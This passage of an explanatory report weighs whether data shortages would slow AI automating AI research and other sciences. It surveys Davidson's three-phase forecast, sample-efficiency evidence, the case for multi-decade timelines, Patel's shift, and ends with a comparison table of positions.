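Developers could train a model to learn better from experience, but Cotra expected this kind of training to be slow, because each training example takes as long as the experience itself. They could start with tasks that take hours and hope that the skill extends to projects that take months. METR's results make that plausible for software, where training on many short tasks seems to have produced skill at much longer ones. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for laboratory work.

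## Would a data shortage delay automated research?

Some forecasters think AI will first become good at AI research, where its developers have the most data, and will then invent learning methods that need far less data for everything else. Others think people will have to collect data on most kinds of work, field by field, before AI can become good at them.

### Three phases of progress

Tom Davidson works through the first view in detail in a September 2026 essay for Forethought. He divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems in a data centre rapidly improve their own software while the supply of chips grows slowly. In the third, AI learns thousands of other jobs across the economy from data on each.

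The first phase ends when a company would make as much progress using only its AI systems as using only human researchers with no AI developed after 2020. Davidson guesses that people and AI together would then make perhaps ten times as much progress as people alone, because their strengths differ.

The essay's main claim, that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, is about the second phase. Davidson is less confident about the first phase and thinks a data shortage might delay it significantly. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce what developers gain from larger pretraining runs. Skills learned through reinforcement learning also seem to carry over only to fairly similar tasks. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers or build training environments for most of the tasks in AI research.

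### Why the second phase might not need more data

Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate from past software progress, where progress means getting the same ability from less compute and data. Davidson argues that such progress doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers need to run many experiments, but they can test a thousand versions of a training method on the same trillion tokens.

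However, much of what researchers measure as software progress may come from better data, and Davidson expects data to become harder to improve. Filtering text, paying experts for demonstrations and building training environments out of existing software all gather good work that people have produced. To go beyond the best human work, AI has to create better examples itself.

Developers could create new training data by letting a model think for longer. Suppose a model suggests poor experiments when it has a minute, but good ones when it has a day to compare a hundred ideas. Developers could train the next model to give the day's answer in a minute, then give that model a day and repeat the process. AI can also practise on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Davidson expects progress to slow only once, when data passes the best human standard. However, data quality is already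 close to that standard in many areas. If progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

New techniques create another problem, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of these about it. An AI that had matched human researchers might then fall behind them when using its own invention, because people can learn a new idea from far fewer examples. AI could write the missing examples, but this takes compute, and there would be little human text to mix with them. Claude Fable 5 failed in Epoch AI's test even when given the text of the relevant paper, which suggests that the problem is real.

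Davidson thinks progress would accelerate despite these difficulties, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made this phase take more than twice as long.

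That limit is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it depends on the slowdown staying roughly the same from step to step. If the slowdown grew so that the four steps took 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as long, every step would take 24 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. This might happen if each new technique were further from anything people had written about. Davidson expects the slowdown to shrink instead, because the paradigm tax disappears once AI can learn a new idea from as few examples as a person.

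### Whether models have learned to need less data

Davidson admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that developers have mostly given models more and better data rather than making them learn more from the same amount.

In the experiment that combined model designs and datasets from different years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 from 2019 to 2025, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*). Under the compute-optimal rule, the newer designs would need about half as much data to reach the same score (√3.7 = 1.9). DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 80,000 times as much text as a person learns from. Closing that gap would take about sixteen halvings, or roughly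 a century if each took six years. If AI made research ten times faster, it would take about ten years.

This extrapolation is crude. A model can be useful without learning everything from as little text as one person reads, and Patel and Han trained only small models. They also point out that new designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure. Still, the results give little evidence that sample efficiency has been improving quickly.

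More recent figures from OpenAI look more dramatic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first, then by about 17% a year.

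A lower loss can come from better methods, more data or more compute, so the figures alone don't show that models learn more from each example. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The loss was also measured on code, which is among the subjects with the most training data.

Davidson's argument also relies on learning outside pretraining. Models already learn from far fewer examples within a session, and Davidson expects them to improve greatly if they can store what they learn as internal signals instead of words. AI might also generate useful practice data from a few real examples, or find a completely different way to learn. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that efficient learning will probably need new paradigms of this kind. Human learning shows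 that such efficiency is possible, but not that AI would discover how to achieve it within a year or two.

It is also uncertain whether software progress would accelerate at all without many new chips. This depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes existing estimates of r as very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below.

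Some new methods help only in training runs with a lot of compute and data, which could reduce r. If software progress were half as fast when training runs stayed the same size, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, now thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training hardly changes in that time. This is a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

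### From the data centre to the laboratory

Davidson expects a learning method developed on digital tasks to work in a laboratory too, because learning methods carry over between subjects much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the learning program AlphaZero can master both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. A new method might still fail to carry over, and AI companies could check by developing it on code and mathematics, then trying it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and some physical tasks.

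A method can work in many subjects and still need data from each one. AlphaZero could generate its own data by playing millions of games of Go against itself, but in cell biology even an excellent learner might fail if the measurements covered too few combinations of genes.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit, called serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose the battery group's test cells go through three charges a day and crack after about 800. Each round of testing takes about nine months, so ten rounds take more than seven years, however many cells the group tests at once. A very efficient learner might need only three rounds, which would still take more than two years. A good simulation could shorten the work, but the group would first need data from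 real cells to check that it predicts cracking correctly.

Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. That is therefore more plausible for running the group's existing tests than for finding a material that passes them.

### Whether AI will automate AI research

The twofold limit doesn't give a date for automated research, because it applies only after AI has matched human AI researchers. If collecting the data needed to reach that point takes ten years instead of two, everything after it happens eight years later.

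Experts disagree about how far this automation will go. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. AI might automate more and more of the research until people did almost none of it. Or automation might keep growing, but with each improvement doing too little to bring about the next.

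People might also remain necessary for some parts of research, such as devising new research programmes, and those parts would limit the overall pace. If AI did 80% of the work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be less than five times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8). Progress might also keep creating new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do.

The participants also discussed "last-mile" data, the large amounts of real-world data that AI might need for each particular task. AI companies can easily collect this data on their own research, but not on other industries. They could therefore automate AI research and still lack the data to use their systems elsewhere. Some participants thought it was obvious that AI good enough for AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected each field to need its own costly data collection.

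Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute. For example, if a model performs poorly with a mouse and keyboard, experts may disagree about whether the cause is a lack of general intelligence or the software connecting it to the computer. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI does more of the research, which would directly test Davidson's forecast.

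AI companies have automated much more of their research since the workshop. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. That work would probably also be hard to record.

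Outsiders can't easily check how close Anthropic is to automating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI may learn research judgement more easily than the scarcity of examples suggests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one.

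### The case for decades

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded the company Mechanize to automate all work, but they did not expect this to happen soon. The outline of their Dwarkesh Podcast interview, recorded as they were launching the company, begins with "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

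*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Erdil doubted that AI research would be much easier to automate than other remote jobs, because it involves many messy details as well as code and reasoning. Erdil also argued that research needs compute and data as well as thought, so a company that ran a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips and data would soon stop benefiting from the extra thinking.

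On this view, compute and data can grow fast enough only if the whole economy grows much faster, which requires AI to have already automated much of it. Davidson's third phase would therefore have to be well under way before the acceleration described in the second phase could happen. Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more compute.

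*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports Mechanize's account that one engineer spends a week building each training environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. If each task needed a hundred environments, sixty engineers could build them all in about two years. Doing the same for a thousand occupations of similar complexity would take 60,000 engineers about two years.

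AI can now do some of the work of building environments. One participant in the Georgetown workshop had used a company's internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them. This labour therefore seems unlikely to delay the automation of AI research by decades. Laboratory science is harder because results take long to arrive.

Reed thinks better sample efficiency won't help with most tasks, because there is no data on them to learn from. Outside programming, the written record consists mostly of descriptions and advice, so Reed compares training on it to learning chess from commentary without any games. Reed thinks AI would have learned to program slowly if the internet had never existed, and that most work lacks data in the same way.

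Reed also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, because AI in an isolated data centre couldn't tell whether a skill learned in simulation worked in reality. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a widely used test. A product's success also depends on the choices of millions of customers, and no data on those choices exists until someone offers them the product. Reed therefore expects AI to become expert in most fields only through wide use, and thinks one way for AI companies to get the data is to run their own businesses.

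The argument about customers applies more to engineering than to basic science. Carmakers' preferences affect which battery they buy, but not how well a pellet conducts ions. But science has a similar problem, because the result of an experiment isn't available until someone runs it. Models' results on virology questions and protein design suggest that Reed probably underestimates how much they can learn from descriptions.

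### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to hold a view similar to Reed's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies would have little reason to build in skills one at a time if they were close to an AI that learned like a person. But in November 2026, he predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

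Patel accepts that AI has mostly solved problems people had already posed, and that mathematicians care more about new concepts. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable, and it can test that. Many advances also combine existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

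One critic objected that someone still has to define the right measure of progress and supply the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that public pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data. Machine learning researchers did this work without being experts in any other subject, so AI that was good at machine learning could do it too. As measures of general ability, Patel suggests a model's loss on unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on data from before 1700.

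This answer is good for AI research but weaker for other sciences, because filtering can't supply a measurement that nobody made. The relativity test has the same problem. Data from before 1700 would not include the nineteenth-century measurements of light and of Mercury's orbit that were evidence for Einstein's theories, so a model might fail for lack of data rather than ability. Like Davidson, Patel relies on better learning methods to extend progress to other fields.

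Later in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at 10–20%. Kokotajlo expected AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI had automated the research. Erdil gave a lower estimate because he saw too little evidence that AI could keep speeding up research with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data.

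Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, about five years earlier than the date implied by the 2025 estimate for remote work. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would be evidence of better sample efficiency if they were unfamiliar and the AI needed little practice, but not if it had trained on thousands of similar ones.

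The table compares these positions. The last column lists observations that would count against each one, most of them inferred from the arguments rather than proposed by the position's supporters.

| Position | Decisive shortage | Research most affected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Forethought | Possibly coverage, until AI matches human AI researchers | AI research | Each new technique costs more to learn than the last, or methods developed on digital tasks fail on physical ones |
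| Erdil | Real-world data, together with compute | All research, including AI research | Progress speeds up several-fold while compute and real data stay nearly fixed |
| Reed | Coverage, because no record of the work exists | Most work other than coding | AI becomes expert at a practical job using only descriptions and simulations |
| Patel | None that would stop AI research | Other sciences, until learning methods improve | Automated researchers raise test scores without improving performance at unfamiliar work |
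| Kokotajlo, in Patel's debate | No lasting shortage | Research of all kinds, but only briefly | AI automates AI research, but new models still need as many examples as before |
| Workshop participants who stress last-mile data, in Toner and colleagues | Coverage of each separate field | Research outside AI companies | AI built for AI research does well in another science with little new data |
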